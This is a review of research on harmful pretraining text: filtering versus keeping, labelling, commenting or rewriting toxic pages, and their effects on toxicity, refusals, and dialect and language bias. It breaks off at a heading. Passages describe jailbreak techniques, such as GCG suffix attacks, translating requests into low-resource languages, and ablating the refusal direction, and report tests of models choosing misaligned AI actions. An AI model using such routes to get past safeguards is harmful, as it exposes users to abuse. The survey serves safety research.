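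## What keeping harmful text in the corpus does, raw, labelled or rewritten

A developer can keep harmful text in the corpus unchanged, or label it, add comments to it or rewrite it, instead of filtering it out. Unchanged toxic text makes a base model write more abuse, but one set of experiments found that it also makes the abuse much easier to suppress afterwards. Researchers have reduced harmful output by adding labels or comments, without removing any text. The largest model in these experiments had 8.3 billion parameters, and the models tested for refusal had 1 to 3 billion.

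### Why rare material might be hard to control

Li and colleagues started from a theory about how models store what they learn. Many features of a text, such as whether it is toxic, seem to correspond to directions in a model's activations. A layer that outputs M numbers per token can have at most M directions at right angles to each other, but a language model has to represent far more features than that, so some of the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

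Overlap makes it hard to change one feature without changing others. If the directions for toxicity and informality were at right angles, researchers could shift the activations away from toxicity without affecting informality. But if the cosine of the angle between them were 0.8, each unit of shift away from toxicity would also move the activations 0.8 of a unit away from informality, so the model would write more formally as it became less toxic.

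The team's measure of this problem is entanglement, a feature's largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Each v is a direction with length 1, so the dot product of two of them is the cosine of the angle between them. The formula uses absolute values because opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, are just as hard to change separately as identical ones.

With more features than dimensions, some entanglement is unavoidable. A result called the Welch bound gives the minimum. For N features in M dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least

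√[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]

For 12 features in 4 dimensions, this is √[8 / (11 × 4)] = √0.182, or about 0.43. This is because the squares of all the cosines, including each direction's cosine of 1 with itself, must add up to at least N²/M, which here is 144/4 = 36. The 12 directions paired with themselves contribute 12, which leaves at least 24 for the other 132 pairs (counting each pair in both orders). The squares for those pairs therefore average at least 0.182, and the largest can't be below the average.

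In a toy experiment with these numbers, Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer with four-dimensional activations on sequences from three simple random processes, which together had 12 features. When one process supplied much less data than the others, its features were more entangled. As its share grew, their entanglement dropped sharply towards that of the well-represented features, about 0.8, which is almost twice the theoretical minimum.

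The team reasoned that toxicity in a filtered web corpus is like the underrepresented process in the toy experiment. Because the corpus contains so little toxic text, the model's direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with its directions for more common concepts. The toy result makes this plausible but can't prove it, since a real model has thousands of dimensions and represents an unknown number of features.

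### Toxic posts in a 1B model

The 4chan experiment tested the idea on language models. The team trained two models on each mixture of C4 and 4chan posts, using different random seeds. They deliberately set the maximum share of 4chan posts too high, at 25%, so that the best amount would fall below it.

Recognition improved on two measures. The models were better at judging whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic, given four examples in the prompt. The team also trained a probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The probes' average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18). This gain is small compared with the one Wu and Wei found from larger models, although the tests differ. It was concentrated in a few heads with high accuracy, which matter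 most for the steering described below.

The team measured entanglement only in the toy model, and higher probe accuracy doesn't by itself show that entanglement is lower. The language models' results fit the theory, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that a model learns more about abuse when it sees more of it.

The models trained on more 4chan posts also saw more text overall, so it is unclear how much of their gain in detection came from the additional tokens. The paper compares models at equal token counts only on MMLU, where accuracy rose from 31.2% without toxic text to 32.8% at a 20% share, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. These scores suggest that the toxic text did not reduce general knowledge.

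### Suppressing toxicity afterwards

The main claim concerns attempts to make these models less toxic, for which the team tried four methods. The first was a prompt asking for respectful and unbiased text. The second was steering, which shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction while it writes. The team steered 30 attention heads away from toxicity at three strengths. The other two were standard kinds of post-training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better answer in each pair.

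The table compares the clean model with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan. Toxicity is the Perspective API score, from 0 to 100. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

| Treatment | ToxiGen toxicity, clean | ToxiGen toxicity, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity, clean | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
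|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
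| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan posts is clearly more toxic than the clean model when neither is treated, but less toxic when both receive the same treatment, whichever one is used. The contrast is clearest with weak steering, which lowers ToxiGen toxicity by 33 points in the model with 4chan posts and by 5 points in the clean one, with almost no increase in loss. When 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

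Strong steering does much more damage. In the model trained with 4chan posts, loss rises from 2.62 to 3.23, so the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls to roughly 54% of what it was. In the clean model, it falls to about 76% of what it was. The lower toxicity scores may partly reflect this damage, since less coherent text may also contain fewer recognisable insults.

The same strength setting evidently affects the two models differently, so it is fairer to compare them at similar loss. The model trained with 4chan posts has about the same loss under medium steering (2.85) as the clean model has under strong steering (2.88). At these settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). Toxic pretraining text therefore seems to help reliably with light steering, while its benefit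 under heavier steering depends on the test.

The DPO result may matter more to developers, because DPO is common in post-training and does not require access to activations at inference. After DPO, the model trained on 10% 4chan data was 11 points less toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen and 17 points less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, with almost the same loss. With supervised fine-tuning, the gain was only about 2 points on either benchmark. DPO may do better because it contrasts better answers with worse ones, and a model can learn from that contrast more easily if it already represents the difference. The DPO result also fits Meta's claim that leaving toxic text in Llama 2's corpus reduced the number of examples needed for safety training.

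The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. The team used GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. With strong steering, attacks on 200 requests succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the model trained with 4chan posts. The gap is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Without steering, attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models.

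All the added toxic text came from one forum, which may have made toxicity unusually easy to suppress. 4chan differs so much in style from C4 that a model could represent "text like 4chan" as a single direction, and steering away from it would remove the abuse along with everything else typical of the forum. In an ordinary corpus, abuse and harmless text appear on the same sites and in the same style. Adding equally informal posts without the abuse would show how much of the effect depends on toxicity itself. The study measured only toxicity and attack success, so a model that was easy to detoxify might still refuse many harmless requests.

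### Labels for toxic text

Developers can keep toxic text in the corpus and label it as toxic. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested this at NVIDIA with models of three sizes in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They cut their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one for toxicity with Perspective API. About 4% of the samples scored 0.5 or more. They put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before 90% of these, and a sentence marking the text as non-toxic before 90% of the samples that scored below 0.1. About two-thirds of the corpus had no label.

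After training, a user can put the non-toxic label in front of a prompt. The table gives the toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations per prompt. In the filtered version, non-toxic samples replaced the toxic ones so that every model trained on the same amount of text.

| Model | Unchanged corpus | Toxic samples replaced | Labelled corpus, no label in prompt | Labelled corpus, non-toxic label in prompt |
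|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357M | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 1.3B | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 8.3B | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from using the label in the prompt. Without it, the models trained on labelled text are more toxic than those trained on filtered text. When the prompt includes the label, toxicity probability falls by 60% at 357M, 64% at 1.3B and 70% at 8.3B compared with the unchanged corpus. This trend is consistent with larger models following their context more closely, but it is based on one model at each size. A version with numerical labels, such as "toxicity: 0.1", worked slightly less well at the two smaller sizes.

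The effect on the models' ability to recognize harmful text is hard to judge because they were poor at it. The team measured AUROC on four tasks from Social Bias Frames, with 32 examples in the prompt. The 357M models scored close to guessing. The 8.3B models averaged 0.547 with the unchanged corpus, 0.610 with filtering and 0.617 with labels, so labels did not clearly help more than filtering.

Filtering helped, which is surprising given the losses that Longpre and colleagues found. Replacing the removed text may explain part of the difference. When Prabhumoye and colleagues removed whole toxic documents without replacing them, a 357M-parameter model's recognition score was 8% lower than an unfiltered model's. They also tested recognition by giving the model examples in a prompt, while Longpre and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on labelled data.

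Li and colleagues tried both kinds of label in their own 1B setting, with mixed results. The sentence labels lowered toxicity from the clean model's 41.40 to 18.99 on ToxiGen, but only from 31.15 to 30.09 on RealToxicityPrompts. This suggests the size of the benefit depends on the corpus and the prompts.

Prabhumoye and colleagues note that someone could also use the labels to get toxic text, by putting the toxic label in front of a prompt. They tested only base models, so they don't report refusal rates or show whether the labels still work after post-training.

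### Rewriting harmful pages

Rewriting goes further than labelling because it removes the original wording. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained SafeLM, a 1.7B model, on a corpus whose harmful pages they had changed in several ways. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) with two classifiers and kept the higher score. They then used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite harmful pages as lessons, podcasts and other explanatory formats, producing about 100 billion tokens of new text.

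One example is a web page with a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, followed by site navigation and an empty comments section. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains lynching and racism.

The team also turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and explains why. They then reworked these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. Training on this corpus therefore exposes a model to refusals long before post-training.

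The team also scattered a special marker for potentially unsafe content through the corpus's harmful passages. This lets a decoding method called SafeBeam use the model as its own detector. As the model writes, SafeBeam tracks several possible continuations and discards the half after which the model gives the marker the highest probability.

The combined changes cut the success rate of attacks on a small model from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on standard benchmarks of general ability. Maini and colleagues also report a modest increase in false refusals, so a greater tendency to refuse may account for part of the reduction.

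Rewriting keeps the subject of a page and much of its information but narrows the range of voices. A model can still learn about racism from a racist rant rewritten as a classroom discussion, but not how people express racism sincerely. That could make the model worse at recognizing abuse in difficult cases, where strict toxicity filters reduced recognition the most.

### Comments beside the original text

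Comments avoid this problem because they leave the harmful text unchanged. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used SafeLM's classifier to find harmful documents, which made up 5.5% of the tokens in a 500-billion-token corpus. A Qwen model then wrote short first-person comments on them, based on a written set of values that the team calls a constitution. Each comment appears at a random point in its document and responds only to the text before it.

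The team also added comments to the same amount of harmless text, so that comments would not appear only next to harmful text. In total, about 10% of documents received a comment. The comments averaged 53 tokens, so they added only 0.55% to the corpus, far less than the rewritten text did in Maini and colleagues' project.

The researchers trained 3B models on the original corpus, a filtered version and three versions with comments at different stages, then gave all the models the same post-training. To imitate filtering, they left the harmful documents in place but did not let the model learn from them. The comparison is well controlled because all the models saw the same documents in the same order. All three models trained with comments resisted jailbreaks better than both the model trained on the original corpus and the one trained on the filtered version.

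In smaller experiments with 1.7B models, comments on both harmful and harmless documents worked better than comments on only one kind. Neutral summaries and comments in the third person did little to improve how well the model followed the constitution, as did learning from the comments but not from the harmful documents around them. This last result is evidence for keeping harmful text, because it suggests that the model benefits from learning the text and the comment together. However, it comes from a single small model, and the constitution test measures how the model chooses between answers, not whether it can identify toxicity.

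*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tests the same idea on a different kind of harmful material: stories and discussions about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. The team trained four 6.9B-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. They gave the models thousands of scenarios, asked which of two actions an AI assistant would take in each, and counted how often the models chose the harmful, or "misaligned", one. The team added documents that matched the scenarios in one set of questions, but wrote none for the other set.

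| Pretraining corpus | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples reduced misaligned choices much more than removing bad ones. The good examples often describe an AI that considers the harmful action and then rejects it, so they are more like a harmful document with a comment than like clean text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on the filtered corpus may not have learned the considerations involved. The test is very different from labelling hate speech, though. It measures what a model predicts an AI assistant will choose, and a model could do well on it and still write abuse when prompted.

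### When in pretraining the material appears

The effect of labelled or rewritten text also depends on when a model sees it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7B-parameter models on 600 billion tokens with the data from *Safety Pretraining*. The models began on safe text only. Depending on the run, the rewritten pages and refusal dialogues were introduced immediately, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never.

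With ordinary sampling, the base models were safest when the material first appeared 20% or 60% of the way through training, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The pattern was much the same after instruction tuning. With SafeBeam, including the material from the start of training worked best, probably because the model had more time to learn which passages go with the marker for unsafe content.

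The model trained on safe text alone may have done badly because it never saw a refusal during pretraining, so its result is not strong evidence against filtering. It missed both the rewritten harmful pages and the refusal dialogues. Training a model on safe text plus refusals would help show whether the filtering or the lack of refusals was responsible. The different starting times also changed how much special material each model saw, although more of it did not always make a model safer.

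Probes separated safe from unsafe web text best in models trained on the harmful material from the beginning, especially with the marker included. Yet these models were not the safest under ordinary sampling. As with refusals in chat models, a clearer internal representation of harm did not by itself lead to safer output.

Other studies suggest that refusals depend heavily on what a model was trained on last. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a partly trained 1B model on different text for the final 500 million tokens of pretraining, equal to about 1% of the model's earlier training data. One copy was trained on ordinary web pages, and another on harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All copies then went through the same post-training.

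After supervised fine-tuning, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO on general preference data then lowered both refusal rates, by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on web pages and by 24.0 in the copy trained on the critiques. On XSTest's harmful prompts, the rates fell by 51.9 and 35.7 points, respectively. These figures are averages over three post-training runs, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance.

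The harmful scenarios protected refusals only when they came last in training, and replacing them with essays and documents about how AI should behave gave little or no protection. The effect also appeared in a 1B Pythia model. But it nearly disappeared when the final text was only a few hundredths of a percent of the size of the earlier training data, so a developer with a corpus of trillions of tokens would need far more than 500 million tokens of such material.

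Minder and colleagues likewise found that adding comments only in the last stage of pretraining was enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks. Early exposure worked better for moral choices. Their 3B model trained with comments from the start chose the risky action in AI dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the one with late comments. The gap was only about 4 points at 1.7B, but the larger model also trained on five times as many tokens, so the wider gap can't be attributed to size alone.

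Tice and colleagues got a different result on moral choices. Adding good examples only at the very end of pretraining worked almost as well as spreading about ten times as many throughout. After post-training, the models made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time with late examples and 13.2% with examples throughout. The two teams used different tests, and Tice and colleagues wrote their examples to match the test scenarios, which may have made the examples easier to learn late.

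### Effects on false refusals

In the best comparison of false refusals, Minder and colleagues tested their 1.7B models and SafeLM on harmless prompts from OR-Bench and XSTest. SafeLM refused 33.2% of them, while their own models refused 13.6% to 17.2%. SafeLM was also harder to attack, so part of its safety evidently came from refusing more readily.

Much of that caution came from post-training. When the team applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, false refusals fell to 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often. The same pretraining can therefore produce a cautious or a permissive assistant, depending on the post-training. Kim and Kim likewise found that the form of the refusals in post-training strongly affects the threshold.

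Among the 1.7B versions with different comments, attack success varied while false refusals differed by less than 4 points, so the gains in robustness are unlikely to come only from refusing more requests of every kind. This is the clearest sign in these studies that commented text can help models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The result doesn't show how well the models would handle minimal pairs, because the prompts in the jailbreak tests were not edited versions of the harmless ones.

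Sam and colleagues also measured false refusals, but with ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset, most of which don't resemble harmful ones. Models that saw the rewritten text and refusals early complied slightly more often under ordinary sampling. With SafeBeam they refused slightly more often, but the answers they did give were more helpful. Because most of the requests were so ordinary, these results are little evidence of how well the models handle harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a computer process.

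### What survives later training

Pretraining text can still affect a model's choices after post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four of their models the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then tested them with a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The model trained on the unchanged corpus still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added good examples. Adding these examples lowered scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points.

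The model trained with added text about AI behaving badly ended up making fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on the unchanged corpus. Tice and colleagues relate this to the results of Li and colleagues, because in both cases bad behaviour was more common in the base model but easier to correct later. The parallel is helpful, as Tice and colleagues' models were nearly seven times the size of Li and colleagues'. But they trained only one model on each corpus, and the added stories were synthetic text about AI, not abuse.

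Refusals are more fragile than these choices. Minder and colleagues trained their finished 3B models further on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. The success rate of one set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and comments from the start of pretraining gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training returned the rate to about 2% in every model. With or without these safety examples, the models with early comments kept their lead on the constitution and on moral dilemmas.

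Fine-tuning on mathematics problems gave a more favourable result in Sam and colleagues' experiment. The starting time made its clearest difference after this fine-tuning. With ordinary sampling, the safest models had seen rewritten text and refusals from about 20% of the way through pretraining, while with SafeBeam the safest had seen them from the beginning. It may matter that these models learned refusals during pretraining, while Minder and colleagues' comments mostly expressed values.

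A clearer representation of harm may also help an attacker. When Minder and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal from their models' activations, refusals broke down in every model, and the models with comments lost the most robustness. The team suggests that a sharper internal distinction between harmful and harmless text may be easier to find and disable. Similarly, if toxic pretraining text gives a model a cleaner direction for toxicity, someone with access to the weights could steer the activations towards abuse instead of away from it.

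## Variety of sources, languages and dialects

A corpus with more varied sources usually also contains more abusive text, so it is hard to tell which of the two improves a model's recognition of abuse. There is little direct evidence on the effect of variety alone, and most of it comes from one set of English models with 1.5 billion parameters, where the two effects still overlap. There is stronger indirect evidence that models do worse on dialects and languages that their training text covers poorly.

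### Leaving out one source at a time

Longpre and colleagues sorted the Pile's 22 collections into nine kinds of source. They trained nine models, each with a different kind left out, and compared them with a model trained on the whole Pile. The table gives each model's average AUROC on the four recognition tests from their toxicity-filter experiments.

| Source left out | Text kept | Recognition, average AUROC | Change in question answering |
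|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.886 | 0 |
| Common Crawl (general web pages) | 73% | 0.869 | −4.8% |
| OpenWeb (a smaller web collection) | 93% | 0.873 | −1.4% |
| Books | 93% | 0.875 | −2.7% |
| Legal | 91% | 0.882 | −0.6% |
| Wikipedia | 98% | 0.883 | −0.3% |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 85% | 0.884 | −1.2% |
| Academic | 87% | 0.886 | +0.2% |
| Social | 99% | 0.887 | +0.4% |
| Code and mathematics | 81% | 0.888 | −0.1% |

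Only the two web collections and the books made much difference to recognition. The amount of text doesn't explain this, since removing code cut the corpus by 19% and did no harm, while books and OpenWeb make up about 7% each. Most of the loss was again on the hardest tests. Without Common Crawl, AUROC fell by an average of about 0.026 on the two rounds of DynaHate and by 0.008 on each of ToxiGen and Social Bias Frames.

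Longpre and colleagues attribute the general usefulness of these three sources to the variety of topics they cover. OpenWeb also has the most varied vocabulary of the nine. But the web collections and books also contain the most toxic text, and leaving any of them out made the models' writing 2% to 6% less toxic. The drop in recognition could therefore come from losing abusive text, as it probably did with the toxicity filters. Question answering also suffered most without these sources, though it has little to do with abuse, which suggests that variety or good writing matters too.

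Each result comes from a single training run. The drops of 0.011 to 0.017 are much larger than the gap of 0.001 between the team's two models trained on unfiltered C4, so chance probably does not explain them, though this rests on only one comparison. The experiment is a poor test of social sources because they make up only about 1% of the Pile. A corpus with far more conversation might give a different result. To isolate the effect of variety, researchers would have to keep the share of toxic text constant while changing the number of sources.

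### Words that change meaning between communities

Reclaimed slurs show why variety in training data might matter. HateCheck contains the hateful sentence "That's only natural for a queer like you" and the harmless "We fought hard for queer rights". Röttger and colleagues tested four hate speech detectors on such cases in 2021. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that the detectors got only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs right, but almost all of the harmless swearing.

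Sabadin and colleagues suggest that swearing for emphasis is common in training text, while slurs used in solidarity are rare. This is plausible, but the test did not vary the training data. The same could be true of quoted abuse if a corpus includes many threats but few reports that quote them.

Insults can also be friendly. Dias Oliva and colleagues found in 2021 that a widely used toxicity classifier rated the accounts of many prominent American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Mock rudeness helps people in that community cope with real hostility, but a classifier trained on other people's comments is likely to label it as abuse.

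No training corpus can supply context that is missing from the input. Sabadin and colleagues give the invented example of a 13-year-old who receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". The sender could be an unknown adult grooming the child or an older sibling planning a surprise present. To distinguish the two cases, a model needs the sender's identity and the earlier conversation in its input.

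### Model size and the dialect gap

In the Gopher family, increasing model size did not make up for a shortage of dialect text, although a larger model might learn more from each example. Rae and colleagues measured perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts a text, on tweets in African American-aligned and white-aligned English. The tweets came from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), which matched tweets' locations with US census data. The labels describe the language, not the author, since not all African Americans speak African American English and not all its speakers are African American.

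Perplexity was higher on the African American-aligned tweets at every model size from 44M to 280B parameters. As the models grew, perplexity fell at roughly the same rate on both sets of tweets, so the gap did not close.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) gives figures for a 1.4B model trained on C4, whose loss was 5.53 on African American English tweets and 4.77 on white-aligned ones. Perplexity is the constant e raised to the power of the loss, so the ratio between the two is

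e^5.53 / e^4.77 = e^0.76 ≈ 2.1

The model's perplexity was therefore about twice as high on African American English. Increasing model size from 417M to 1.4B parameters lowered the loss on C4 text by 0.25, a third of the loss gap between the dialects.

People may tweet about different things in different places, so part of this gap could be due to topic. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reduced that problem by using tweets in African American English paired with equivalents in white-aligned English. GPT-2 medium's perplexity was still about three times as high on the African American English versions.

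A model that predicts ordinary speech in a dialect poorly has probably also learned less about which remarks in it are hostile. But a model with high perplexity on a dialect could still label insults in it correctly, and Rae and colleagues did not test for this. Their results are from 2021, and current models train on far more text, so the size of the gap may have changed.

### Minority text lost to filters and detoxification

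Filters can worsen a shortage of dialect text. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined what C4's word-list filter had removed. They used a model trained on tweets to assign each document to the variety of English it most resembled.

| Variety of English | Documents removed by the word list | Share of the documents left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
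| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The word list removed African American English at almost seven times the rate of white-aligned English. But it isn't the main reason this dialect is so rare in C4. Working back from the removal rates, African American English would make up only about 0.11% of the documents without the list. Some of it may have gone at an earlier stage, when C4 kept only pages that language-identification software rated as at least 99% likely to be English. The 2016 study of tweets found that such software works less well on African American English. A developer who wants to cover the dialect would probably have to add new sources as well as drop the word list. (The model for identifying dialects may also miss some of the African American English on web pages, which differ from tweets.)

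Much of the text the list removed was not obscene. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% fell into groups of largely sexual documents, and others dealt with medicine, law or politics. The list was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of any other identity. When Dodge and colleagues read a small sample of removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

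Classifier-based filters also affect groups unequally. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, researchers trained 1.4B-parameter models on C4 after removing documents with toxicity scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. Filtering raised the loss on all kinds of text, but more for African American English than for white-aligned English. The unfiltered model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but the filtered models did worse on the text about women.

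Quality filters can favour particular writers. Longpre and colleagues cite research finding that GPT-3's quality filter gave higher ratings to writing from wealthier postcodes, while its ratings matched neither factual accuracy nor literary acclaim. In their own experiments, quality filters improved average recognition, but that average could hide losses for particular dialects.

Detoxifying a model after pretraining can also make it disproportionately worse at predicting text that is in African American English or mentions minority identities. Xu and colleagues applied four methods to GPT-2 medium, including further training on non-toxic text and steering with a toxicity classifier. With classifier steering, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Increasing the strength of another method to an extreme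 setting raised the ratio of perplexity on African American English to perplexity on white-aligned English from about 3 to almost 400. The gap between dialects grew with strength under every method that changed the model's predictions.

Human judges saw the effect in the detoxified models' text, which stayed on topic less well when the prompt was in African American English. Xu and colleagues used only 50 prompts per dialect, and GPT-2 is very old, so the exact figures matter less than the mechanism. Each method relied on comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and those labels were biased.

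### Dialect bias in labels

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that several widely used hate speech datasets linked features of African American English with toxicity. Models trained on them were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites a false positive rate of up to 46% for such text. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber in which classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets flagged African American English as abusive more often than standard English.

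Part of the bias comes from what annotators know about the text, and their beliefs also matter. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them it was probably in African American English. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Perspective API's scores for anti-Black text matched these annotators' ratings more closely than those of the other annotators.

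Labels that wrongly mark harmless remarks in a dialect as offensive can affect a model at two stages. Developers use classifiers trained on such labels to filter pretraining text, which reduces coverage of the dialect. They may then use similar labels in post-training, which teaches the model to treat the dialect itself as a sign of offensive content. Adding more dialect text to the corpus addresses only the first problem, so a model with excellent pretraining coverage could still learn the bias during fine-tuning.

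The same bias can make a model's output look worse than it is. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Perspective API flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 72% of prompts in African American English and 59% of white-aligned prompts. When people rated 100 continuations for each dialect, the average toxicity was almost the same, at 0.11 and 0.10. After strict filtering of the training data, the flagged shares were still 22% and 14%, while the human ratings fell to 0.02 and 0.04.

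All these figures date from 2019 to 2021. Modern guard models learn from different labels and may treat dialect more fairly, but these figures can't show whether they do.

### Toxic text and refusals in other languages

Coverage differs much more between languages. Jain and colleagues tested multilingual models on 5,000 prompts in each of 17 languages. All the models wrote highly toxic continuations in Hindi and Czech, and their toxicity scores were lowest in Russian and Dutch. The table groups the languages by how much text and other data exists for them and gives the average toxicity for each group.

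| Model | High-resource languages | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 1.1B | 0.176 | 0.168 | 0.198 |
| BLOOMZ 3B | 0.173 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.222 |
| Aya 101 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.212 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.216 |

Every model was most toxic in the low-resource group. In BLOOMZ, toxicity rose by 0.024 in this group between 1.1B and 7.1B parameters, but by no more than 0.006 in the other two. This is weak evidence for an effect of pretraining data. The groups reflect the resources that exist for each language, not its share of any model's corpus, and all 17 languages, even those in the low-resource group, are fairly well resourced by world standards. The groups may also be uneven in size, so one or two languages could account for much of the difference. Perspective API also has biases between languages.

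Jain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the Hindi result: most pretraining corpora contain little Hindi, and developers do little safety training in it. Their test can't separate the two, but another of their comparisons isolates post-training. They tested two chat versions of Gemma 7B, one trained on human preferences and the other on AI-generated preferences, all in English. The version trained on AI preferences wrote less toxic text in English, while the other wrote less toxic text in the remaining languages. Both started from the same base model, so the difference must come from post-training, which can evidently change which languages a model handles best even when all its examples are in English.

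Refusals also transfer poorly between languages. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages, which raised the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. In a 2024 study by Deng and colleagues, prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful content as prompts in high-resource ones, even when users were not trying to get around the safeguards.

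If a model gives a useful answer to a translated request, its pretraining must have covered the language at least partly. This suggests that the missing refusals are due to post-training, where safety work has focused overwhelmingly on English. But weak pretraining coverage could also contribute if a model can follow a request in a language without representing its harmfulness clearly. Probing the same model on the same requests in several languages would help to distinguish these explanations. The two studies also cover only harmful requests, so they don't show whether false refusals are more common in those languages.

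### Guard models in many languages

Developers have quickly added languages to guard models. PolyGuard, released in 2025, covers 17 languages, and Qwen3Guard covers 119. According to Sabadin and colleagues, much of the multilingual training data for such models is machine-translated from English safety data. Translated data can teach a guard model what a threat looks like in another language, but it is unlikely to include local slurs or insults that have no English equivalent. A guard model that covers many languages may therefore still cover only a narrow range of harms.

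Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a simple word list to two current multilingual guard models, in eleven languages. They used cases that contrast harmful messages with harmless ones of similar form, and compared each system's AUROC with the balanced accuracy of an individual native speaker. Balanced accuracy is

(share of harmful cases flagged + share of harmless cases passed) / 2

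This comparison favours the systems because AUROC is calculated from a system's whole ranking of cases, while a person makes a single yes-or-no decision about each. Even so, the systems scored lower than the native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language.

More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best and worst languages widened. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because a word list and a guard model differ in almost every way. It also can't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, since a guard model might do badly in romanised Hindi because its base model had learned little of it or because its safety examples left it out.

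False positive rates alone can be misleading. A guard model that has almost no ability in a language may flag very few messages, so it will rarely remove harmless posts and could appear to treat that language's speakers best. In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues, the language that a system handled worst could look the most fairly treated by this measure. In one system, though, the same language had both the highest rate of wrongly flagged messages and the highest rate of missed harm.

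## How model size and data composition act together

Developers usually change model size and training text together, so they need to know whether a finding about training data in a 1B model still holds at 70B. In the few studies that have varied both, filtering out a technical subject worked better in larger models, while the effect of unsafe images hardly changed with size. None of these studies tested minimal pairs of harmful and harmless text.

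### An equation for the joint effect

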